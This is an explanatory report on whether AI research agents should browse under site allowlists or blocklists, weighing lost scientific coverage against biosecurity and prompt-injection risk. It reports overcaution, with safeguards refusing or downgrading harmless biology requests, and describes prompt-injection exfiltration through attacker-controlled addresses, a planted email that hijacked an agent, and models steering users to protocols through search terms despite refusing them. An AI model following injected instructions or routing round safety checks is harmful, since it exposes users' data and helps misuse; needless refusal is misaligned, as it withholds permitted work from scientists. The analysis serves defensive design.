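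### Sources nobody thought to list

Suppose an ecologist asks why eelgrass is disappearing from a bay in Japan. The journal papers all report the decline but give different causes. The best record of water temperature is in a local fisheries report, in Japanese. The only survey from the 1990s is in a doctoral thesis in a university repository. One paper relied on code hosted on GitHub, where a user has pointed out an error in how the code handles missing data. A laboratory notes on its website that it changed its sensors in 2011, which explains a sudden jump in the temperature readings.

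Few curators would have approved the fisheries office's website before anyone asked about eelgrass. They could add it afterwards, but only if the ecologist noticed something was missing. If the fisheries report was also the agent's only lead to the thesis, the agent would miss both.

Gaps in an allowlist matter more when a question needs several sources. If the allowlist has a 90% chance of including each source, and a question needs five, the agent can reach all five only 59% of the time. This assumes the gaps are independent, and the figure would be higher in a subject where most of the work comes from the same few publishers.

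OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes a small test in which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten hard biology questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. Some answers were in a single publication, and others were in a specific set of publications. ChatGPT agent, which could browse at length, answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer system. The test suggests that finding the right publication matters a lot for hard questions, but those publications may all have been in journals that a good allowlist would include.

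Wider reading also lets an agent check sources against each other. When OpenAI investigated ChatGPT agent's apparent mistakes on a test of simple facts, it found cases where the expected answer might be wrong, including some where Wikipedia may have been inaccurate.

### A shorter list to get right

A blocklist may also take less work to compile. Suppose 30,000 sites hold something useful to science and 300 exist mainly to help people do harm (both numbers are invented). If a curator has time to judge 600 sites and can find the harmful ones, they could cover all of those but only 2% of the useful ones. Under a blocklist, an agent can still read the useful sites the curator overlooked, and blocking a site that exists to sell weapons removes almost nothing of use to science.

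This arithmetic works only if harmful material is mostly on sites of that kind, which is the weakest part of the case.

### Safeguards that judge the request

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, check its answers automatically and ban people who keep making them. These measures can work wherever the agent finds its information.

The best reason to think listed exclusions might be enough comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help, tailored to their own problems, at many stages, so it is less concerned about one bad answer getting past one safeguard. If OpenAI is right, an operator with good monitoring can set a lower w (the number of useful pages worth losing to exclude one hazardous page) than an operator with no monitoring.

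When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it described the risk as help that malicious people could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. By that standard, the main worry is what the model adds to public pages, so it makes sense to check its answers.

ChatGPT agent had two automatic checks for dangerous biology. A fast classifier flagged biology content, and a slower reasoning model classified whether it was dangerous. The checks covered users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. In OpenAI's tests, the first caught 96% of biology content and the second 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. Together they would catch about 80% of dangerous content if both rates held for the same material.

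OpenAI also gave novices quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents. With search engines but no language model, they averaged 44.7% on one quiz and 37.8% on the other. With ChatGPT agent and its safeguards, they averaged 50.5% and 36.9%. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so the agent may still have helped a little.

Models have also become better at ignoring planted instructions. On OpenAI's automated attacks, the defense success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Over 100 independent attacks, that would cut the chance of at least one attack succeeding from 98% to 19%, which is still high for an agent with access to private data.

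Supporters of open browsing tend to leave out that these safeguards also flag or refuse harmless material. About a third of the content that ChatGPT agent's second check flagged in the difficult set was not dangerous. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Claude Fable 5 switched to a less capable model so often on biology questions that Anthropic retuned it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these switches fell by about 85%.

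Much of this burden falls on biologists, who are among the people open browsing is supposed to help. An agent that can read every paper on a virus but won't discuss the methods may be useless to them. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting vetted life-science organisations receive more detailed answers.

### The blocklists OpenAI has described

OpenAI combined a blocklist with other safeguards in ChatGPT's research agent, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). To prevent disallowed content, such as guidance for violence, OpenAI used further training, a blocklist, automatic checks on the output and monitoring for abuse. It also used a blocklist to protect privacy, because an agent can assemble a revealing profile of someone from scattered details. To defend against prompt injection, OpenAI trained the model to resist attacks and prevented it from constructing arbitrary addresses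 to visit. The card does not list a blocklist among these defenses.

OpenAI does not specify in its description of these measures whether the entries were websites, search terms or people's names. It did say that it blocked ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities.

Neither card publishes the list or measures its effect separately. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the list secret, because it would help people find harmful sites. But it could have reported results with the blocklist on and off without naming any sites.

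The closest result is a privacy test of OpenAI's deep research agent. On 55 handwritten examples, the agent scored 96% for following OpenAI's rules on personal data, against 69% for a version OpenAI calls "rails free". On 200 synthetic examples, the scores were 98% and 78%. The comparison does not separate the blocklist from the other safeguards, so the blocklist might account for most of the difference or hardly any of it.

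OpenAI also set different policies for different tools. ChatGPT agent's browser had a blocklist, but at launch the terminal where it ran code could download only images, certain datasets (such as commonly used government ones) and related information. Deep research's code tool had no internet access. OpenAI evidently thought open access suited reading better than running programs.

In 2026 the three largest American developers emphasize what models do more than which sites they visit. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards covers refusals, monitoring, action against accounts and special access for trusted users, and does not mention a site blocklist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable's additional safeguards as preventing certain tasks in fields such as biology. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups its measures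 under training, safeguards during use, monitoring and account enforcement, AI control, and trusted access. The companies may still block sites, since a blocklist could be part of one of these categories or of a particular product.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists site blocklists among several protections for its browser agent and gives adult sites and known pirated-content sites as examples. Anthropic admits that it has probably not found every site in these categories. Neither category has much to do with weapons, though blocking pirated content could affect scientists if the blocklist includes the unauthorised libraries where some of them get papers. For organisations with sensitive data, Anthropic recommends a restrictive allowlist instead.

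### OpenAI's objection to trusted-site lists

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against relying on lists of trusted sites to stop private data from leaking through web addresses, which is a narrower purpose than choosing what an agent reads. An attacker could use a web page to trick an agent into opening an address on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end. Websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so the attacker could read the email address in those records even if the agent's answer never included it.

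OpenAI accepts that limiting the agent to well-known sites helps, but many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a tool that checks only the first domain can end up on an attacker's site. OpenAI also argues that a rigid list causes frequent warnings and false alarms, which can teach people to click through without thinking.

OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, keeps an index of the addresses it finds on the public web. If an address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If it isn't, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

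The index is closer to an allowlist than to a blocklist, because it is in effect an enormous list of approved addresses compiled by software. OpenAI objects to trusting a whole site because of its reputation, but the agent still cannot automatically open an address that is missing from the index.

The problem with redirects applies to scientific reading too, but a tool can solve it by checking every destination, as Claude Desktop's page fetcher does. Blocklists need the same check. The problem with warnings applies less, because it requires a person who sees them, and an agent reading 200 papers overnight under a strict allowlist just fails to open some of them. The closest equivalent is an administrator who gets so many requests for new sites that they start approving them without looking.

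OpenAI's address check could also hinder research, because many scientific databases create an address from each query and a crawler may never have seen that exact address. A laboratory might accept this limitation to protect an unpublished compound, which an agent could reveal just by putting its name in an address. But the check offers no protection against hazardous content. OpenAI says it does not vouch for what a page contains, and a dangerous protocol that has been public for ten years would probably pass.

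Some attacks would get past either kind of domain list. OpenAI describes a malicious email that worked 50% of the time in testing when a user asked for deep research on their inbox. OpenAI concludes that developers should limit what a manipulated agent can do, because they cannot expect to filter out every manipulative message.

### Where the hazardous material is

For a blocklist to work well, hazardous material has to be concentrated as well as rare. Suppose ten pages explain how to do something dangerous. If they are all on two extremist sites, two blocklist entries exclude them without blocking any scientific papers. If each is in a different journal archive of 50,000 papers, excluding those ten pages would mean blocking half a million papers.

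Some harmful material is concentrated on sites whose purpose a curator can recognise, such as illegal markets and piracy sites. Groups that promote violence are harder to block because they also use ordinary platforms. OpenAI reports that an outside tester used deep research to find such a group's social media and communication channels. Blocking a social network's domain to exclude the group would also block every other account on it.

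Dangerous biological information seems much less concentrated. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested a version of ChatGPT agent without its safety measures. They found that it could effectively synthesise published literature on modifying and creating biological threats, but didn't help significantly more than existing resources with designing new ones. Two virologists from SecureBio found that its accurate citations and links made information in obscure publications easier to reach. An agent that can find a forgotten thesis for the ecologist can therefore also help someone find a dangerous method in an obscure paper.

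OpenAI also considered that users could combine individually harmless pieces of information into something dangerous, in which case no single page would belong on a blocklist. None of this measures the share of hazardous pages a real blocklist would miss, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a few hundred entries could cover dangerous biology.

Supporters can reply that a blocklist only has to be one of several safeguards. Suppose the other safeguards miss 20% of dangerous answers, roughly the figure for ChatGPT agent's two checks, and a blocklist removes the sources behind half of all dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 10% of dangerous answers get through. If the blocklist also misses the source of every answer that the other safeguards miss, 20% still get through.

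In biology, the real figure is probably closer to 20% than to 10%. A blocklist is unlikely to include a respected journal, and an automatic check is most likely to be uncertain about text that reads like ordinary science, so both may miss the same dual-use paper. A blocklist would help more against crude instructions on an extremist site, although the other safeguards should already catch many of those. Software that inspects each page before the model reads it could help with the journal paper, but it would have the same difficulty with text that reads like ordinary science.

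The other layers of defense also need to be reliable. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent's defenses and warned that they depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which it called a potential single point of failure. But it found the agent more resistant to attempts to extract dangerous biology than comparable models it had tested. An operator who builds an agent on a downloaded model may not have any monitoring of this kind. If the blocklist is a biology agent's only layer of defense, the case for giving that agent the whole web is weak.

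## How much research ability an allowlist costs

An allowlist deprives an agent only of the literature it would otherwise have found and read. That is less than all the literature outside the list, because publishers charge for much of it and some websites block automated visitors.

### A search for 102 known articles

To measure what an agent misses, researchers need a complete list of what it should have found. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a list of articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The list came from an earlier review led by Schultz, which found 102 peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase, dating from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 relied on it for part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it in passing.

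In July and August 2026 the researchers gave five AI tools the same prompt, asking for as many articles containing the phrase as possible.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 |
| At least one of the five | 57 |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so it may have found more. Each tool also missed important articles, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss the plume in substance. The researchers did not score a sixth tool because it had used the review's own public dataset, a case of search-time contamination.

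Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The researchers ran each twice more with an identical prompt, once with no login and once after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. With the login, Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79.

Subscriptions explain only part of that jump. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free one year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without a login the agent found none of the society's 11 articles. The website didn't block Codex, which found 8. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and cut off Claude Code after 15 results. Logging in gave the agents subscription access and also got them past some of these blocks, so the test can't separate the two effects.

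An agent can also miss articles in sources it has permission to search. Wiley provides many older articles in *Weather*, a Royal Meteorological Society magazine, only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. Web of Science, a large subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. Approving Web of Science but not Google Scholar could therefore lose more articles than leaving out a publisher.

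The researchers then gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles, so the tools did not have to search for them. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Two experts who did not know which tool had written which literature review found the reviews largely accurate but not very insightful. The prompt may partly explain the lack of insight, since the researchers wrote it to prevent errors and did not ask for interpretation. When asked what scientists should study next, Codex and Claude Code proposed topics close to those in the published review, while NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps already identified in the articles.

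A perfect collection of sources was therefore not enough for a good review, and it didn't prevent every sourcing error. NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, attributed a referee's sentence about one article's manuscript to the article itself.

These results come from one topic and one run of each tool per task, and newer models may search better. The topic is also unusual because the search depended on an exact phrase, which often appeared only deep in an article.

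### A ceiling for two approved publishers

Al Kalbani and colleagues did not test an allowlist, but they counted articles by publisher, which gives an upper limit on how many an allowlist would let an agent reach. If a weather research group approved only the AMS and Wiley, which publishes the Royal Meteorological Society's journals, its agent could reach at most 73 of the 102 articles (72%), with 11 from the AMS and 62 from Wiley.

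| | In the benchmark | Codex, no login | Claude Code, no login |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Wiley | 62 | 21 | 12 |
| Both | 73 | 29 | 12 |
| All publishers | 102 | 42 | 15 |

An agent would retrieve far fewer than 73. If the list had simply removed other publishers from the results, Codex's total would have dropped from 42 to 29 and Claude Code's from 15 to 12.

An allowlist can block more articles when an agent has better access. With the library login, each agent found 53 of the Wiley articles. Even if Codex also found all 11 from the AMS, the list would have blocked at least 18 of its 82 articles.

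The login still matters more than the list. Codex found 53 Wiley articles with a login, more than the 42 it found from all publishers combined without one. On these numbers, a group that had to choose would do better with two approved publishers and a subscription than with the open web and no subscription, though the open web with a subscription would be better still. The comparison overstates how well the list would work, because Codex could use Google Scholar to find those Wiley articles. With only two publishers approved, it would have to rely on the search tools on their sites.

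A percentage also doesn't show which articles are missing. Two of the four articles specifically about the plume are outside the list. The 1986 article that popularised the name appeared in the UK Met Office's *Meteorological Magazine*, and the other, a 2010 study, appeared in an Elsevier journal. At least one of the five tools found each of them. The only one of the four that every tool missed is in *Weather*, which the list allows.

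The group could raise the ceiling to at least 83 by approving Elsevier and Copernicus, whose journals *Atmospheric Research* and *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences* published ten of the articles. The other 19 are in journals that published only one or two each. A curator might need to add many more entries to cover them, and would have little reason to expect any particular one of those journals to matter.

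### A curated collection against the open web

A more direct comparison comes from outside science. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a University of Iceland system that answers the public's questions about the European Union. At the time, Iceland was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume membership talks.

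The system used Google's Gemini models to answer 287 questions twice, once by searching about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web. Because the service had no users yet, a model wrote the questions using material from the public debate. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers.

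The reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the collection's answers. Of the 179 questions for which they reviewed both answers, 82 were addressed only by the web answer and 8 only by the collection's. Among the collection's answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the service's material was insufficient.

The extra answers from the web often had weak sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers (35%), mostly as untrustworthy. Their most common complaints were about partisan outlets and opinion pieces. They flagged a source in only 6% of the collection's answers, but they could flag the collection's articles only for being out of date, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others and were about as likely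 to address the question, so a reader would have had trouble spotting them.

Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers would have published 87% of the collection's with no more than minor edits, compared with 72% of the web's. Factual accuracy was similar. Multiplying the publishable shares by the answer rates gives about 42 usable answers per 100 questions for the collection and 66 for the web. The web also produced more bad answers that looked usable.

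Einarsson and colleagues also listed trusted domains in the web version's prompt and asked the model to prefer them, but did not enforce this. When they removed the list in a separate test, the share of citations to those domains fell from 21% to 12%. Even with the list, about four in five citations were to other domains, so a list in a prompt is a poor guide to what an enforced allowlist would do.

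Much of this does not apply to science. The collection was tiny and nobody had updated it since 2013, while OpenScholar's has 45 million papers. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and relatively little high-quality text online. Searches about a referendum also return partisan writing, which is mostly absent from searches about protein folding.

The effect of a collection's age probably carries over to scientific allowlists. Even if experts choose every document well, the agent may be unable to answer a question about last year. The refusals are less likely to carry over, which is a disadvantage for these allowlists. With 670 articles, the model could often tell that nothing covered the question. A collection of millions of papers nearly always contains something relevant, so an agent is more likely to write a confident answer from an incomplete set of studies.

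### How much science is free to read

Many research agents read only open-access papers, which anyone can read without paying. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) call this a basic limit of the agent they built and collect estimates of how much research the restriction excludes.

| Field | Share of papers that are open access |
|---|---|
| All new papers | About 46–50% |
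| Astronomy, tropical medicine, fertility research | Over 80% |
| Biomedical research and computational biology | About 50–55% |
| Pharmacy, chemical engineering | Under 10% |

The figures for individual fields come mostly from 2018 sources and may well be too low now, but the differences between fields are large enough to matter. If a question needs three papers, and each is open access independently of the others, the agent could read all three for about half of such questions in a field where 80% of papers are open access, but for only one in a thousand where 10% are.

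Open access also favours researchers who can pay. Weidener and colleagues report that authors in high-income countries wrote about 80% of the articles that carried a publication fee. Some leading journals charge about €9,500 to €11,390 to make one article free to read. An agent that reads only open-access papers may see less work from poorer countries and from the most prominent journals.

Allowlists cause only part of this loss, because an agent browsing the whole web without a subscription runs into the same paywalls. Open browsing helps when the author has put a free copy on a personal page or in a university repository that the list leaves out.

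Some developers restrict an agent to open-access papers because it can do more with a full paper than with an abstract. *Distribird* (2026) describes a tool that searches the literature for plausible values to use in scientific models. The tool searches two academic indexes for open-access papers only, so that it can retrieve the full text, and offers an optional web search for papers that the indexes miss.

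### Tests that change the permitted sources

In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) compared the same models on neurology questions, with and without an allowlist. They put 130 questions, half factual and half describing a patient, to three models from the AI search company Perplexity. Each model answered every question four times with the open web and four times with only two domains, aan.com and neurology.org. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setting had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

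| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Here the allowlist made every model more accurate. This result supports the value of source quality much more strongly than what Agnoli and colleagues found with Google's AI Overviews, perhaps because the Perplexity models relied more on what they retrieved. For the two stronger models, almost all of the gain came from answers that had been incomplete or slightly inaccurate, and the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed.

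However, all 130 questions came from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, and the two approved domains belong to the academy and its journals, so the researchers knew the list covered the answers. Their test shows that an allowlist can help by removing distractions, but it doesn't measure how much an agent loses when the answer is elsewhere. The benefit may also be smaller with today's models. It was 18 percentage points for the weakest model tested and 8 for the other two, and all three are from early 2025.

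*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test across computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half of the 1,200 questions required finding one particular paper from clues such as its number of authors, a result in one of its figures and the papers it cites. The rest required finding background reading on a research topic. An open-source research agent, DR Tulu, answered the questions first with web search and then with a closed collection of nearly 200,000 open-access papers.

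With the closed collection, its score on the first kind of question rose from 42.0% to 81.2%. Its score on the second kind, which reflects how many of the relevant papers it found and counts the most relevant ones double, rose from 17.4% to 30.7%. Again, the researchers had built the collection to contain the answers. They changed the search engine as well as the sources, so either change could account for the improvement.

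The search engine made a big difference. The agent scored 81.2% with BM25, a 1990s method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, returning ten results per search. With the same papers but a newer search model, ReasonIR, returning five results, it scored 38.7%, slightly worse than on the open web. DR Tulu tends to write its queries as strings of keywords, which suit BM25. An operator could choose excellent sources and still lose most of the benefit by using a search tool that doesn't suit the agent.

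No published experiment appears to isolate how much an allowlist reduces an agent's research ability on scientific questions when nobody has ensured that the list contains the answers. Researchers could measure this by having one group of scientists write the questions and another group, who had not seen them, write the list, then comparing an agent's performance with and without the list. Until someone does this, any single figure for the loss is a guess.

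### Settled clinical questions and systematic reviews

The existing evidence suggests that the loss depends heavily on the task. It is probably smallest for settled clinical questions, such as which drug a guideline recommends first for a common type of seizure. A professional body has already read the studies and published its conclusion in a known place, which a short list can cover. Masanneck and colleagues' results suggest that the agent may do better on such questions without the rest of the web. The loss is probably larger when the same doctor asks about a rare side effect that was first reported last month.

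In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that meets fixed criteria. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested how well Elicit, an AI research assistant, could repeat four published evidence reviews. Elicit searched one index, Semantic Scholar, which gave it access to over 126 million papers. It found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%.

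Most of the loss in Lau and Golder's figures happened inside a source that Elicit was already allowed to use, though Weidener and colleagues cite this result as evidence of what tools lose by being limited to open-access papers. Across the four reviews, Elicit's initial search missed 91 of the studies in the original reviews. Semantic Scholar listed 76 of those, and 51 of the 76 were open access. Elicit left these studies out because it selected only the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant. It then wrongly screened out another 34 that it had found. Better access could have helped with some of the missing studies.

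In the same comparison, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. At least six of them were not in MEDLINE or Embase, the two databases medical reviewers rely on most. An allowlist of those two databases would seem reasonable, but it would have excluded those studies.

Systematic reviewers already use something like an allowlist, since they choose their databases in advance and report them so that others can repeat the search. But their lists are long. For one of the four reviews, on the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity, the researchers searched 15 databases, followed citations and browsed the websites of relevant organisations. An agent could do this work with an allowlist without losing much if the list were equally broad and the agent could add sources it found through citations. It would miss too much with a list written for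 quick clinical questions.

### Laboratory work and new fields

A scientist whose experiment has failed may need a protocol, a gene's database record or a spreadsheet attached to someone else's paper. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote the more than 1,900 tasks in *LABBench2* to test AI models on biology research of this kind. To decide which databases mattered, they used a language model to identify where the data for 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited. With suggestions from experts, the list came to 43 sources.

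That number alone is more than twice the 20 preferred domains that Google's CX Agent Studio accepts, although some of the databases may share a domain. Biologists also need patents and clinical trial records. The test has 327 questions about patents, trials and databases, and an agent limited to journals probably couldn't answer most of them. For troubleshooting, the most useful page might be a manufacturer's product sheet or a forum post about a faulty batch of reagent.

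Approving these sources would not make an agent good at using them. When Laurent and colleagues gave models web search and the ability to run code, scores improved substantially on questions about papers, patents and trials. Databases and supplementary files remained difficult, partly because an agent has to choose the right record among similar names and read many kinds of file. The researchers compared models with and without tools, but did not vary the permitted sources. If an agent can't yet use a database, leaving it off the list takes away very little research ability. The loss will grow as agents improve, so an operator should review the list whenever the model changes.

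In new fields, nobody yet knows where the important work will appear. *Paper Circle* (2026) describes a system that searched an average of 8.7 sources at a time during 81 sessions, mostly on topics in AI. Of the 21,115 papers it collected, 70.9% were not retrievable from the preprint server arXiv alone, 80.4% from Semantic Scholar alone, and an estimated 36.9% from Google Scholar alone. These figures exaggerate the loss of useful work because they count every paper the system collected, regardless of quality. Still, they suggest that a single approved index would be a poor choice, even in a field whose researchers are known for posting their papers freely.

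The 102-article test gives another reason to expect large losses in new fields. Without a login, Codex found 59% of the articles published from 2020 onward but only 28% of those from before 2000. Paywalls and scanned pages already keep an agent on the open web from reaching much of the older literature, so an allowlist has less left to remove. The agent can reach more of the recent work, so it loses more when an allowlist omits the sites where that work appears.

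Before building anything, an operator can roughly estimate the loss by taking the reference lists of a few recent papers on the subject and counting how many entries the agent could open under the proposed allowlist. If it could open 45 out of 50, the list may be good enough for most questions, but 20 would be too few. The count will be somewhat too favourable, because the papers' authors could cite only what they had found, and they probably looked first in the same well-known places as the curator.

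## Hazards inside approved sources

An allowlist does nothing about hazards inside approved sources. Journal editors and reviewers mainly judge whether research is sound and worth reading, and research that is both can still help someone make a weapon. Other papers on the same sites are wrong, and a few contain hidden instructions to AI systems.

### Two disputed decisions to publish

In 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian scientists who had been looking for a way to control mouse plagues. They had engineered a form of mousepox that was much more dangerous to mice than they expected. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and critics argued that the result should not have been published. The scientists said they wanted to warn people. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council discussed the case and recommended that experts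 review the riskiest kinds of experiment before anyone carries them out.

The next big dispute began before publication. In late 2011 *Science* was considering a paper on H5N1 bird flu from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam, and *Nature* was considering one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to restrict the details to people with a good reason to see them. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both journals published in full a few months later.

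An operator who approves the websites of *Science* and *Nature* accepts the outcome of that dispute, probably without thinking about it. A third of the specialists who voted on Fouchier's revised paper still opposed publishing it in full. Someone compiling a list of domains has far less time than those specialists had, and usually no training in biosecurity.

The board's decision also differed from the operator's because the board had to weigh the risk of misuse against benefits to every flu laboratory in the world. An operator whose agent answers questions about diabetes gets none of those benefits and could leave both papers out without losing anything. These two papers are famous enough to exclude by name, but most dual-use research has never caused a public argument, so a curator has no list of it to work from.

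### Hazardous and harmless papers from one database

PubMed appears on almost any sensible list for medical research. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, also got their hazardous biology texts there. They wrote multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They also tested ways to remove such knowledge from a model, which required one set of texts containing knowledge to remove and another containing knowledge to keep.

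For biology, both sets consisted of papers from PubMed, so a domain list would treat them identically. The set to forget included papers the question writers had used. The set to keep was a sample of general biology papers, excluding those the question writers had used and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics.

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues also took both sets from a single site, GitHub. A language model rated each candidate for the hazardous set from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and they kept only passages that scored at least 9. In both fields they had to sort individual documents because the two sets came from the same website.

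Not every paper in the biology set should be treated as dangerous. Li and colleagues deliberately asked about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, such as an earlier step or one component, and experts removed questions they considered sensitive. An unskilled person could also easily look up some of the topics online. The benchmark is good evidence that hazardous subjects are well represented in PubMed, but it doesn't measure how many papers there would materially help an attacker.

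This knowledge can also be found outside PubMed. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on another method of making models forget, searched the hazardous set for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that a substantial share of the benchmark's questions depend on knowledge from outside the set.

Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that it is hard to remove the hazardous part of a subject and leave the rest. The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after they tried to do this. Random guessing would score 25%.

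| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |

The model kept nearly all its knowledge of general biology but lost its knowledge of ordinary virology along with the hazardous material. A larger model, Yi-34B, also lost its knowledge of virology. These results may reflect a blunt method more than anything about virology, and removing a document from a collection is different from changing a model. Still, an operator who excludes papers by topic should expect a similar pattern, in which virologists are severely affected even though the overall loss is small.

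### Finding obscure papers

SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 are the clearest evidence that skill at searching the literature is useful to both scientists and attackers. On ten questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But OpenAI reports that the agent, like o3, failed 15 hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio judged the two systems about equal on tasks where finding and analysing several sources helped little.

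The ten literature questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, since finding an obscure paper takes the same skill however the paper is used. SecureBio's virologists noticed that a user could also ask for background, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no trained refusals. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most. They also found wrong details that could set someone with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars, so an agent can give bad advice about papers even when it finds the right ones.

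Models have improved a lot since then. The ten questions came from World-Class Bio, a 96-question test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on the full test in April 2026, according to SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, higher than any human expert who took the test. Neither score is comparable with four out of ten, because SecureBio had chosen those ten questions partly for being too hard for o3. The newest assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement in biology.

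GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% whether or not it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so tools seem to have helped it little on these questions. This weakens the case for using any kind of source list to block hazardous knowledge. If the model already knows what is in a specialist's paper, keeping the paper out of its search results achieves less than it would have in 2025. A list should still matter for recent findings and for exact details that a model is unlikely to reproduce from memory, such as a long genetic sequence.

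Refusals don't fully separate the two uses either. In the April tests, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoints avoided writing out explicit protocols but supplied search terms for finding existing ones and guided users toward databases. If those databases are on the approved list, a user can enter the search terms into a less careful agent.

### Hazards from combining papers

Reading papers together can produce knowledge that none of them contains. In the standard example, which is benign, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that one group of papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and another described how fish oil affects the blood. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

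An agent could combine information from several approved papers into something dangerous. One paper might describe a property of a virus, another a laboratory technique, and a third a way around a practical difficulty, each harmless enough to publish. Checking papers one at a time would miss the danger, and there are too many combinations to check, since a thousand papers make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

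Accidental gaps in a good allowlist offer little protection against a dangerous plan. Suppose the plan needs five pieces of information, and the list has a 90% chance of including each one. The agent would find all five only 59% of the time. But scientists often repeat one another's methods and results in their papers. If each piece appears in two places, each with an independent 90% chance of being on the list, the chance of finding all five rises to 95%. Making the list more useful to scientists shrinks the gaps further.

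The mechanism is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Some of SecureBio's ten questions tested the relevant skill, assembling an answer from several publications, but OpenAI does not say how many of the agent's four correct answers were to those questions. Signature Science's experts saw no significant extra help with designing new threats. Li and colleagues write that a model that scores badly on their benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one that scores well may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order.

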